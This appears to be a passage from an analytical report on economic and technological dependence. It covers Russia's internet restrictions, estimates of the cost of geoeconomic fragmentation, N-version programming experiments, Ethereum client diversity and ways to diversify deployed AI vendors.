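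Messaging is the clearest example of users moving from a foreign hub to a domestic one. Russia promoted Max, a state-backed messenger, while restricting WhatsApp and Telegram. By July 2026, Max reached more people in a month than any other messenger in Russia (Vedomosti, *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России*, 2026). That month, its developer, VK, announced that the major mobile carriers would stop charging for the data Max uses (The Moscow Times, *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger*, 2026).

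The move is not complete. In the fall, WhatsApp's Russian audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026).

People who have left WhatsApp no longer depend on its American owner, Meta, but they depend more on a company that the Russian state can direct, and their alternatives have become worse. In the participation constraint, blocking foreign services lowers V°, what a user has left after refusing a demand. Whitelisting lowers it for businesses too, because an online shop removed from the list loses its mobile customers when only approved sites work. In August 2026 the digital development ministry began acting against whitelisted sites that carried banned content or advertised VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack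 down on banned sites* (2026).

The evidence suggests that the split has protected the Russian state more than Russian users. The state is less exposed to decisions by foreign companies and governments and has more power over its residents. Users gained some protection against foreign cut-offs, but they lost services that most foreign suppliers had not tried to withdraw.

### Adding a payment channel

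Banks have reduced their dependence on a foreign hub without giving up their foreign connections. Russia ran its own messaging system, SPFS, alongside SWIFT for years before the European Union barred SWIFT from serving several large Russian banks in 2022. China opened CIPS in 2015 to clear and settle international payments in its own currency. Many banks that use CIPS still send the instructions through SWIFT, so it is only a partial alternative. A bank could join SPFS or CIPS and keep all its existing connections, whereas a Russian who moves from WhatsApp to Max may lose contact with people abroad.

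A second channel protects people only if they use it. In 2019 Germany, France and Britain created INSTEX, a company meant to help European firms trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023, because European firms had too much business in the United States to risk using it.

### Counting the costs

To estimate the cost of shutdowns, researchers must first decide which outages were shutdowns. The advocacy group Access Now counts an outage only when there is strong evidence that a government caused it, such as an official statement or information from an insider. FREE Network points out that this makes each recorded case reliable but probably misses many in repressive countries, where such evidence is hard to get. Even so, the data show that shutdowns in Russia rose steeply from 2021, and faster still after the invasion of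 Ukraine.

FREE Network cites an estimate that government-imposed outages cost $19.7 billion worldwide in 2025. Researchers usually calculate such figures from the length of each outage, the number of people affected and the internet's share of the economy. For example, if a country produces $6 billion a day, 5 percent of it through the internet, a one-day shutdown in a region with 2 percent of the population costs about $6 million. This method can overstate the loss, because people may buy things a day later. It can also miss lasting damage, such as customers giving up on a service. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell by 40 percent in some Russian regions in the first half of 2026, but that doesn't show how much income was lost, and some of the traffic probably moved to home connections.

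Tight control of the media may harm governments in another way. FREE Network describes research arguing that it deprives rulers of information they need, because local officials have less reason to do their jobs well when nobody can report on them.

The usual evidence on data localization comes from economic models. In 2015 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favors open trade, projected that Russia's data law would reduce national income by about 0.3 percent. Its economists estimated how much data rules lower productivity in industries that use a lot of data, then put those losses into a model of the whole economy. Sanctions and war have since made the projection almost impossible to check. The projection also covered only normal times, so it left out what a company loses when its data center burns and it has no copy of its data abroad.

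## What does fragmenting the world economy cost?

Beyond single barriers like Russia's data law, economists have estimated what would happen if the whole world economy split into rival blocs. They call this geoeconomic fragmentation, in which governments use policy to reverse economic integration, often for strategic reasons. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the best-known figures. It puts the long-run loss from restricting trade at between 0.2 and almost 7 percent of world output. If technology stopped crossing borders too, some countries could lose 8 to 12 percent of their output.

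Aiyar and colleagues compiled this range from the results of four studies, which assume different blocs and barriers, rather than from a model of their own. Both ends of the trade range come from one study, by the IMF economists Bolhuis, Chen and Kett. The 8 and 12 percent figures are losses for the worst-hit countries in two other studies, so they are not comparable with a loss for the whole world. The fourth study estimated that ending trade in energy and high-tech goods between two blocs would cost 1.2 percent of world output, or 1.5 percent with extra barriers in other sectors.

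Officials tend to quote the top of the range. The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* puts a 7 percent loss at about $7.4 trillion, the size of the French and German economies combined. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva still cited the figure in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank leaders warn fragmentation threatens growth* (2026). She was more concerned about the effects of countries not cooperating, such as duplicate investments and slower science.

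Her deputy at the time, Gita Gopinath, gave more informative estimates in a December speech, the IMF's *Cold War II* (2023). If trade ended completely between two blocs, drawn according to how countries had voted on a UN resolution about Ukraine, the world would lose about 2.5 percent of its output, or as much as 7 percent if economies adjusted poorly.

### Splitting high-tech trade

In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues examined what would happen if major powers stopped trading electronics, machinery and transport equipment with each other. They modeled three splits: China against the United States, China against the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a three-way split among China, the United States and Germany. For each, they ran one scenario in which other countries could trade with every side and one in which they had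 to join the side they traded with most.

They raised non-tariff barriers, such as bans and licensing rules, until at least 95 percent of the high-tech trade between the sides disappeared. This meant doubling the barriers on transport equipment and quadrupling them on electronics, which buyers find harder to replace.

In the model by Cerdeiro and colleagues, countries lose in three ways. First, exporters lose customers while importers pay more; second, workers and capital move into industries where the country is less productive; and third, knowledge spreads more slowly. Using data on patents and research spending, the researchers estimated that foreign research had added 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year to productivity in the leading economies between 2000 and 2013. They assumed that the part from countries on the other side of the split would vanish for eight years and then recover over three.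 Growth then returns to normal, but output is permanently lower than it would have been.

Many economies lose around 5 percent of their output in these scenarios, and China usually loses most. If China and the United States split, Japan gains slightly if it can trade with both, because it picks up some of the trade they lose with each other, but it loses if it has to join China's side. Only four of the other countries in the model trade more with China than with the OECD, so a split that forces every country to choose between the two leaves China nearly alone.

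### Splitting all trade

Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, modeled a broader break between a Western and an Eastern bloc. They assigned countries to blocs by how often each voted with the United States or China at the United Nations. Their harshest scenario raised the cost of trading between blocs by about 160 percentage points, which nearly eliminated that trade. A milder one raised tariffs between the blocs by 32 percentage points.

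Fragmentation lowers income mainly because firms learn less from foreign products. A manufacturer that imports good components gets ideas from their design. If it has to buy worse components from its own bloc, it loses quality and also innovates more slowly. By 2040, Western regions lose 1 to 8 percent of real income in these scenarios (median 4 percent), and Eastern regions lose 8 to 12 percent (median 10.5 percent).

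India loses 7 to 10 percent from slower learning. Its static losses, which leave out any change in innovation, are only 1 to 2 percent, because it is a large country that buys mostly from domestic producers. Russia, which is richer and bought fewer Western components, loses little from slower learning. Latin America's losses more than doubled when Góes and Bekkers moved it from the Western to the Eastern bloc.

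These results probably exaggerate the importance of imports. Góes and Bekkers chose the strength of the learning effect that made their model best match countries' growth from 2004 to 2019, but they acknowledge that poor countries may have caught up for other reasons. India's loss also depends on the assumption, based on its votes, that it would belong to China's bloc. That seems unlikely, given the two countries' long-running border dispute.

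### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the answer is how easily buyers can replace foreign goods. In the simplest trade models, which Góes and Bekkers use as their starting point, a country's gains from trade depend on just two numbers. One is *d*, the share of its spending that goes to domestic goods. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how strongly trade responds to its cost and is high when replacements are easy to find. A country that lost all its foreign trade would lose this share of its income:

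1 − d^(1/ε)

If 80 percent of spending is domestic, the loss is about 4 percent when ε is 5 and nearly 11 percent when ε is 2.

The study by Bolhuis, Chen and Kett allows a comparison between ease of adjustment and the depth of the split. These are its estimates of the long-run loss of world output:

| | Easy adjustment | Hard adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Partial restrictions between blocs | 0.2% | 1% |
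| No trade between blocs | 1.9% | 6.9% |

The loss is about four or five times as large when firms struggle to find new suppliers as when they find them easily, and seven to ten times as large under a complete break as under partial restrictions. This is fairly good news for governments, because they have more control over how far they separate their economies than over how easily firms adjust.

The early losses from a split can be much larger than the lasting ones, because rebuilding a supply chain takes years and replacements are harder to find in the short run. In a European Central Bank paper, *The economic costs of supply chain decoupling*, Attinasi, Boeckelmann and Meunier study how much wages that do not adjust add to the short-run losses. Losses from slower learning, by contrast, start small and build up.

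Assumptions about how knowledge spreads explain a large disagreement over the cost of splitting trade in only some industries. When Góes and Bekkers confined their split to electronic equipment, losses fell to between 0.4 and 1.9 percent. Cerdeiro and colleagues also restricted only high-tech trade, yet found losses of around 5 percent for many economies. They included more industries, but they also assumed that productivity gains from the other side's research would stop for eight years. In Góes and Bekkers's model, firms lose only the ideas that come with the components they stop importing. Assuming a complete stop seems too strong, since engineers can read a foreign patent without buying the product. It would be more realistic if governments also restricted research partnerships and the movement of scientists.

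The losses also depend on the form of the barrier. A tariff raises prices, but the government collects the money, whereas nobody collects the added costs of a ban or a licensing delay. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation in a Multi-Country GVC Model* (Serfaty and Stumpner, 2026) accordingly finds larger losses from higher trade costs than from tariffs.

### What fragmentation has cost so far

Trade and investment increasingly follow political lines, though governments have not split the world economy in two. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, trade between a US-aligned group of countries and a China-aligned one fell about 12 percent more than trade within the groups. Foreign investment projects fell about 20 percent more, according to Air Freight News' *US-China tensions fragmenting trade and investment, IMF finds*. The trade-development website eTrade for all reports that the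 gap in trade stabilized in 2023 and 2024 but widened again in 2025, when US imports from China fell 29 percent.

Less trade also now follows common rules. The most-favored-nation rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally requires a country to offer all members the same tariffs. The share of world trade on these terms fell from 80 percent in 2024 to 72 percent, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026).

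The cost of fragmentation so far is harder to determine. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) puts the loss at $213 to $307 billion a year, or about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of world output, near the bottom of the IMF range. The Forum and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman modeled the effects of current tariffs, investment restrictions and other policies, so the figure is an estimate of what the policies should cost rather than a tally of losses. They also estimate that the policies add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to world inflation.

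In *Playing with Blocs*, Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier period, 2015 to 2023, and found no loss from fragmentation. They inferred changes in trade barriers from changes in trade among 187 countries. They concluded that barriers between two countries had risen if trade between them fell by more than changes in each country's overall trade would predict. By this measure, 43 countries moved toward the United States, 46 moved toward China and 98 did neither. American imports from China fell by 40 percent relative to the size of the US economy, but both countries traded more with others.

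Bonadio and colleagues then put the changes into a model of 66 economies. Real income in the median country rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percent, because barriers fell within blocs even as they rose between them. In total, 51 of the 66 economies gained.

The finding is good evidence that the world adapted well, but the new barriers may still have done harm. Countries might have gained more if barriers had fallen within blocs without rising between them. The model also omits lost learning, economies of scale and the cost of finding new suppliers. The data end before the large tariff increases of 2025, and the World Economic Forum's estimate concerns those later policies, so the two results are compatible.

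Investment related to AI also supported trade, accounting for almost half of the growth in goods trade in 2025, according to the WTO, and may have hidden some of the damage from fragmentation. In its October 2026 forecast, the IMF said companies had adapted well so far but warned that their room to adapt is limited and that fragmentation may weigh more heavily on efficiency (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*).

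Predictions of a much sharper break have not come true so far. In April 2025 the WTO expected trade in goods between the United States and China to fall by 81 percent, RTÉ reported. The two governments later lowered their highest tariffs.

### Newer scenarios

Recent estimates of a deep split are close to the older ones. The World Economic Forum's worst case is a loss of 6.4 percent of world output. Xinhua's *WTO warns weakened trade rules could leave global GDP up to 10 pct lower* (2026) summarizes three scenarios for 2050 that the WTO published in September 2026. If trade cooperation shrinks to geopolitical blocs, world output is 5.1 percent below baseline and exports are 18.6 percent below. If a patchwork of free trade agreements replaces the common rules, output is 6.9 percent below baseline and exports are 26.9 percent below.

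The WTO's headline figure of 10 percent compares the patchwork with a future in which countries strengthen the rules and output ends up 2.9 percent above the baseline, so it includes gains that nobody has yet made. The WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, stressed that the scenarios are not predictions, according to *WTO报告推演三种未来情景* (冯, 2026).

### Who would lose most

Poor countries have the most to lose in nearly all of these studies. Their technology is less advanced, so they gain more from foreign ideas, and they have less money to soften a shock. Aiyar, Presbitero and Ruta's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation* reports that Bolhuis and colleagues expect low-income countries to lose 4.3 percent in a severe split, largely because many depend on trade in raw materials. BNN Bloomberg's *WTO says global trade system at critical juncture, urges reform* (2026) reports a similar warning from the WTO.

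Another study in the book, by Javorcik and colleagues, modeled nearly prohibitive trade barriers between two blocs and found that world output would fall by up to 4.6 percent. Countries that trade heavily with both blocs would lose the most, while large economies that trade relatively little, such as the United States, would lose less.

The studies disagree about whether neutral countries gain or lose. Serfaty and Stumpner find that they typically gain, since they can sell to both blocs and replace some of the trade between them. This makes blocs unstable, because each member would do better by becoming neutral. But in the World Economic Forum's most extreme scenario, countries outside the blocs lose 10.7 percent, much more than the world average. Most of these are poorer countries that have small capital markets and depend on foreign money. Gopinath's speech suggests that both findings could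 be right, because neutral countries gain business in a mild split but may have a larger share of a much smaller total in an extreme one.

It is less clear who loses most within rich countries. Aiyar and colleagues expect low-income consumers to suffer most from higher prices. The World Economic Forum estimates that current policies reduce the real wages of high-skilled Americans by 0.66 percent, twice the reduction for low-skilled Americans.

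### What protection would have to be worth

These models measure lost efficiency but mostly leave out what a country gains by becoming harder to coerce. This omission is serious because governments usually justify splitting on security grounds. Cerdeiro and colleagues note that nearly every economy in their model loses, which they take as a sign that the motives for decoupling are mainly non-economic. A government could accept every estimate above and still decide that the added security justifies the losses.

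Whether it should depends on how often it expects trouble and how bad the trouble would be. Suppose a country can make itself safe from a foreign cut-off by joining a closed bloc, at a permanent cost of *c* percent of its income a year. Let *p* be the chance each year that a cut-off would otherwise begin, *L* the percentage of income the country would lose in each year of it, and *D* its length in years. Joining the bloc pays, on average, if

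p × L × D > c

For a permanent loss of 2 percent, the country would have to believe something like this:

| Income lost each year of a cut-off | Length | How often cut-offs would have to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | Every 5 years |
| 10% | 3 years | Every 15 years |
| 20% | 5 years | Every 50 years |

If the bloc would prevent only half of the damage, cut-offs would have to come twice as often to justify it.

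The last row describes a catastrophe, and a country that fears one might reasonably give up 2 percent of its income to avoid it. The case is much weaker for a typical country. Clayton and colleagues estimate that losing all trade and finance with the United States and its allies would reduce the average country's profits by about 16 percent, or its income by perhaps 3 percent. Giving up 2 percent of income every year to avoid that risk would make sense only if the country expected to be cut off for about two years in every three.

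This comparison makes blocs look worse than they are in one respect. The 3 percent figure assumes that firms have time to find new suppliers, which they would not have in a sudden cut-off.

Coercion can also harm a country without a cut-off, because the country may make concessions to avoid one. The losses from these concessions are added to *p* × *L* × *D* in the comparison. If a country gives up 1 percent of its income every year to keep its access, only another 1 percent in expected annual damage from cut-offs is needed to justify leaving. However, a country would refuse to concede more than it would lose from a cut-off.

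Governments may also want to pay more than the average loss, as people do when they buy insurance. Some of what they want to protect, such as the ability to fight a war, isn't part of national income. But the 2 percent estimate of the cost may also be too low. Aiyar and colleagues warn that existing estimates are not an upper bound, because no study combines lost trade with lost migration, investment and cooperation on problems such as pandemics.

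Splitting the world economy into blocs could also change the odds of a conflict. Staiger pointed out that steps one side takes to reduce its vulnerability can make the other side feel more vulnerable and lead to a cycle of restrictions and retaliation. If forming a bloc makes a confrontation more likely, the bloc has to prevent more damage to justify the same economic loss.

### Full blocs or a few critical inputs

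A government can protect itself without joining a closed bloc if it keeps trading with everyone and finds second suppliers for the few inputs that would hurt most to lose. Most leverage comes from near-monopolies, so this could remove much of the danger.

The cut-off in the middle row of the table costs 10 percent of income for three years, or 30 percent of one year's income in total. Second suppliers that cost 0.1 percent of income a year and prevented half of that damage would be worth having even if the country expected a cut-off only once in 150 years. Moving to a closed bloc to prevent the other half, at another 1.9 percent a year, would be worth it only if cut-offs began at least every eight years or so. These numbers are invented, but the order, with second suppliers before a closed bloc, should hold for most countries because the first few precautions reduce the damage left for a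 full split to prevent.

In the speech, Gopinath similarly advised governments to intervene only in a narrow set of products and technologies. She said that before bringing production home, they should check whether less risky regions really lack suppliers and what a disruption would cost. Aiyar and colleagues cite evidence that diversifying suppliers protects supply chains better than moving production home or to friendly countries, although company executives increasingly talk about such moves.

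Policies that governments call "de-risking" can be much broader than this. In an article published by the Japan Economic Foundation, IMF economists found that global growth could slow noticeably if China and the OECD countries made large-scale moves to produce at home or buy from friendly countries instead of each other. Even a split limited to one industry can be costly, as the loss of up to 1.9 percent from separating electronics shows.

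Rearranging trade can also cost money without reducing dependence. Electronics companies have moved production from China to Vietnam to avoid American tariffs, but Vietnam gets most of its inputs from China. Many manufacturers opening plants in Mexico to supply the United States are Chinese. A study of American tariffs in Aiyar, Presbitero and Ruta's book found that the countries replacing China as suppliers were often closely tied to its supply chains, and that such ties mattered especially in strategic industries. American buyers then have longer supply chains and may still lose their supplies if China stops exporting parts.

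By the end of 2023, growth in trade between blocs had fallen behind growth in trade within them, for ordinary products as well as strategic ones. Companies' own caution may explain some of this, but countries are still giving up trade that had little to do with their security.

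## Did deliberate diversity work in earlier software systems?

A second supplier helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Economists can rarely test whether it would, but software engineers can write several versions of a program, run them on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. Their results suggest that deliberate diversity prevents many failures, though far fewer than it would if the versions failed independently.

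### The argument over Windows

In the early 2000s, more than 90 percent of personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called this a monoculture, a population of users who all rely on nearly the same system, and compared it to planting a single crop. A worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads fastest when almost every machine it reaches has the same flaw. The Slammer worm spread this way earlier in 2003, although Microsoft had published a fix six months before.

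Geer and colleagues argued that redundancy does not protect against a worm, because the worm can reach every identical copy. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that other companies needed to make compatible products, because people could not stop using Microsoft Office while everyone they worked with used it.

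The claim that a 50 percent cap on any one system's share would end the danger seems too optimistic, because an attack that disabled half of a country's hospital computers would still be a disaster. A sensible cap depends on how much of a service can fail before the rest can't cope.

Critics replied that attackers go after whatever is popular. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg pointed out that Macintosh users had regular virus problems in the early 1990s, when Apple had more than a tenth of the market. More systems may well attract more attacks, but each would reach fewer machines. Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about attacks that reach nearly every machine.

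The extra work is a more serious problem. Each system needs its own updates and staff who understand it, so an organization with a fixed budget may end up securing all of them badly. Whether diversity is worth this work depends on what the attacker wants. An organization with two systems can keep working if someone shuts one down. But if both systems hold the same confidential records, an intruder only has to break into the weaker one, so diversity can make spying easier.

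Microsoft later added some diversity within Windows. In 2006 it announced that the next version, Vista, would scramble the layout of its code so that an attack that worked on one machine would be less likely to work on the next. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer, who had lost a job at a security company after the 2003 paper, felt "total vindication". Scrambling helps against worms, but it doesn't protect against capture by Microsoft or by someone who breaks into Microsoft's systems, because every copy of Windows still gets its updates from Microsoft.

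### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers of safety-critical systems had already tried a more ambitious method called N-version programming. Several teams separately each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, a majority will fail together in about three runs in a million.

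Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar data, check conditions such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had gone through several million tests.

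The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Diversity still helped a good deal. The published counts imply that three of the programs, chosen at random and deciding by majority vote, would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, a nineteenth of the average program's failure rate. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

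About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and so did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The experiment did have limits, since the programmers were students and the longest program had only about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

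Two versions can also be useful without a vote if there is a safe way to respond when they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. This kind of check misses an error only when both programs make the same error.

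### Why separate programs fail together

The students' shared mistakes suggest that some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out the consequences in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined picking programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. The chance that one program fails on a random input is then the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ].

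On any particular input, two separately chosen programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that they fail together is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which Eckhardt and Lee thought would almost never happen. So we should expect even programmers who never speak to each other to write programs that fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

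Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each hard input makes half of all programs fail, and that the other 99 percent cause no failures. One program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.25 percent, because they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on only 0.0025 percent, a hundredth as many. Adding the second program still halves the number of inputs on which every program fails.

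Eckhardt and Lee also calculated an example that they considered more realistic, in which nearly 99 percent of inputs cause no failures and the hardest inputs cause a tenth of the programs to fail. A vote among five programs then reduces failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. To get below one failure in a billion runs, an engineer would need 17 programs instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

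Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60 percent of all programs fail on an input, the vote will usually be wrong on that input, and adding more versions makes a wrong result more likely.

These averages describe ordinary use, in which inputs arrive more or less at random. An attacker instead looks for the inputs with the highest θ. In the 1 percent example, an attacker who found one of the hard inputs could keep sending it and defeat half of all programs each time. Diversity would then help by keeping the other half working.

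Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in teams' development environments would have little effect on the faults that make their programs fail together. Knight and Leveson had suggested copying hardware engineers, who look for ways that several parts could fail at once and change the designs to prevent such failures.

It's also hard to prove that such efforts have worked. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of a program fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and were independent, they would fail together about once in 11,000 years, which is far too rare to check by testing.

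N-version programming stayed mostly in safety-critical systems because writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. Now that AI has made code much cheaper to write, people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). How well it works will depend on how often AI models make the same mistakes.

### Ethereum's thresholds

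Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether, relies on deliberate diversity. Its computers keep a shared record of transactions. People called validators deposit ether as a guarantee of good behavior, and their computers vote on each new batch of transactions, or block. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it, and reversing it would then cost many of them their deposits.

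An Ethereum validator runs two programs called clients, one to process transactions and another to handle the voting. Separate teams have written several clients in different programming languages, all to a common specification so that they can communicate with each other. For each job, Ethereum's developers want no client to run on more than a third of the network.

Ethereum's guide *Client diversity* explains that the limit follows from the two-thirds rule. If a client with less than a third of the votes fails, the others can still make blocks final. If its share is more than a third, the others can't, and users can't be sure that their transactions will stand. With more than two thirds, a faulty client could make an invalid version of the record final by itself. Validators who had voted for that version could lose their deposits when they tried to return to the correct one.

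The same thresholds apply if an intruder or a dishonest developer captures a client. An attacker who controls a third of the votes can withhold finality, and one who controls two thirds can alter the record.

Diversity helped Ethereum survive an attack in 2016. The attackers exploited a flaw that made Geth, the dominant client, repeat a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not have the flaw and kept the network running while developers fixed Geth.

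In May 2023, clients failed together. Validators sent out many votes that referred to old blocks, and Prysm, a voting client, used up its computing resources checking them. Prysm had only about 33 percent of the network, but Teku, a smaller client, struggled with the same votes. At the worst point, fewer than a third of validators were taking part. Finality stopped for about 25 minutes on one day and about an hour on the next, according to *Mainnet postmortems* by Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm.

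The network recovered without anyone intervening, partly because Lighthouse, another client, discarded the troublesome votes and kept running. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reports that Prysm and Teku later adopted similar fixes. Offchain Labs noted that Prysm's approach might have worked better if the network had split into competing versions of the record. Using both approaches was therefore valuable because nobody knew in advance which problem would occur.

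Clients can also share a flaw because they share components. In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026) described a networking library flaw, reported by the Ethereum Foundation's security team, that could crash software using the library. If several clients use the same library, one flaw could do more damage than each client's separate share of the network suggests.

### The Prysm failure of December 2025

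On December 4, 2025, Prysm failed again in much the same way. A recent change to its code made it rebuild old states of the network to check votes from computers that seemed to have fallen behind. Some Prysm machines tried to process the same kind of vote more than 700 times at once, and nearly all Prysm machines became too slow to do their work.

Participation, the share of validators whose votes arrived, fell to 75 percent. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and validators lost roughly 382 ether in rewards. But blocks kept becoming final, and Offchain Labs said that users noticed little. The company has an interest in playing down its failure, but participation stayed above the two-thirds needed for finality, which supports its account. The margin was fairly small, since losing another 9 percent of validators would have stopped finality.

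Prysm's share at the time is uncertain. *Client diversity* put it at about 31 percent in October. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) used records from a service that supplies validators with blocks. In the week after the failure, validators using only Prysm accounted for 15 percent of the blocks, and Prysm played some part in at most 38 percent. The drop in participation suggests the share that failed was about a quarter.

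Offchain Labs heard about the problem at 3:30 a.m. UTC and announced a workaround about an hour later. According to the developers' *Post Fusaka issues summary*, validators only had to restart Prysm with a different setting. Participation was back above 95 percent by 7:12.

### Why it worked, and where it is weakening

Ethereum's clients do not fail independently, as the failures of May 2023 showed, but their diversity has still kept faults from becoming much worse. It helped that users did not have to switch to anything. All clients follow a common standard, so the votes of Lighthouse and the others counted as usual while Prysm was down. A worm would also reach fewer people if some used Windows and others used Macs, but someone with an infected PC could not carry on with a neighbor's Mac.

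Moving validators permanently to another client takes longer. After a fault in Nethermind, a smaller client, took validators offline for four hours, people began to worry about a failure in Geth, which an estimated 84 percent of validators used. Only 6 percent of operators had changed clients a week later, according to Blockworks' *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*. But by October 2025, Geth's share was about 41 percent.

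Published estimates of each client's share probably contributed to that shift, because they let validators see the danger. Validators also had a financial reason to avoid a client that most others used, because Ethereum's penalties for backing an invalid record grow with the number of validators who make the same mistake. Windows users faced no comparable penalty for choosing the most popular system.

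Some validators go further and run several clients at once, voting only when enough of them agree, which is N-version programming. The tools for this don't guarantee diversity, though. In a sample of validators who share their duties among several machines, Data Always found that 38 percent of blocks involved only one voting client.

These pressures have not stopped Lighthouse from growing. Offchain Labs warned after the December failure that Lighthouse might have more than 56 percent of the network. Data Always found no meaningful move to it in the following two weeks, but its share had already risen during 2025. Estimates have become less certain since a widely used measurement tool stopped working that year. Data Always found that validators using only Lighthouse accounted for 45 percent of the blocks in its sample. Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics* gives Lighthouse about 55 percent,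 but counts computers instead of deposits. By any of these estimates, a fault in Lighthouse like the one in Prysm would stop Ethereum from finalizing blocks.

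## How could deployed AI be diversified, and what would it cost?

Ethereum's developers created diversity by writing several programs that follow the same specification. A hospital or bank that uses AI usually can't build its own model, but it can choose how many models to use, where to get them and how to divide the work among them.

### What can vary

A buyer can vary the vendor, the model family, the training data, the cloud that runs the model and the country whose laws apply to it. Each choice protects against a different problem. A second vendor helps if the first closes the buyer's account. But two vendors may sell the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, so a buyer worried about a flaw in the model also needs a second model family. A second cloud helps if an intruder shuts down the first, and a supplier in another country helps if the first supplier's government orders it to cut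 off service.

Training data is harder to vary. Models from different developers often have similar designs, overlapping data and similar training methods, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how much diversity a developer can get from a single dataset. It studies simple yes-or-no classifiers, such as a program that decides who gets a loan. Some of a classifier's mistakes come from chance in training. Training several classifiers on the same data with different random settings makes it less likely that they will all share such a mistake.

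Other mistakes come from gaps in the data. If the data include nobody from a small group of creditworthy people, every classifier may turn that group down. Retraining on the same data won't help, but using separate datasets would. If each classifier has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant, three trained on independent data would all reject that person only one time in a thousand, but they need three times as much data. These results concern much simpler systems than a chatbot, though missing data is a problem for both.

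A buyer can also add checks that don't use AI. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining different models, prompts (the instructions a model receives) and ways of reasoning with human review and fixed rules. A rule that blocks any payment above a certain amount doesn't have a language model's blind spots.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a tested backup. The buyer opens an account with a second vendor, writes a prompt that suits the second model, and regularly runs sample tasks through it. If the main model is unavailable, software or an employee redirects requests to the backup. A backup protects mainly against withholding. The main vendor can still observe everything in normal times, and the backup helps against altering only after someone notices it and switches.

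The tests matter because a backup otherwise runs only in an emergency. In the blog post *Two Model Vendors, One Feature*, the engineer Pan calls this the worst time to discover that the second model formats dates differently or refuses requests the first would have answered. Switching is also difficult in the middle of an answer because the user has already begun to read it.

A buyer can instead split its everyday work between vendors, for example, by sending 60 percent of customer emails to one model and 40 percent to another. If one vendor withholds service, the rest of the work continues, and the buyer already knows that the other model can do the job. Each vendor sees only some of the emails, and an altered model affects only some of the replies.

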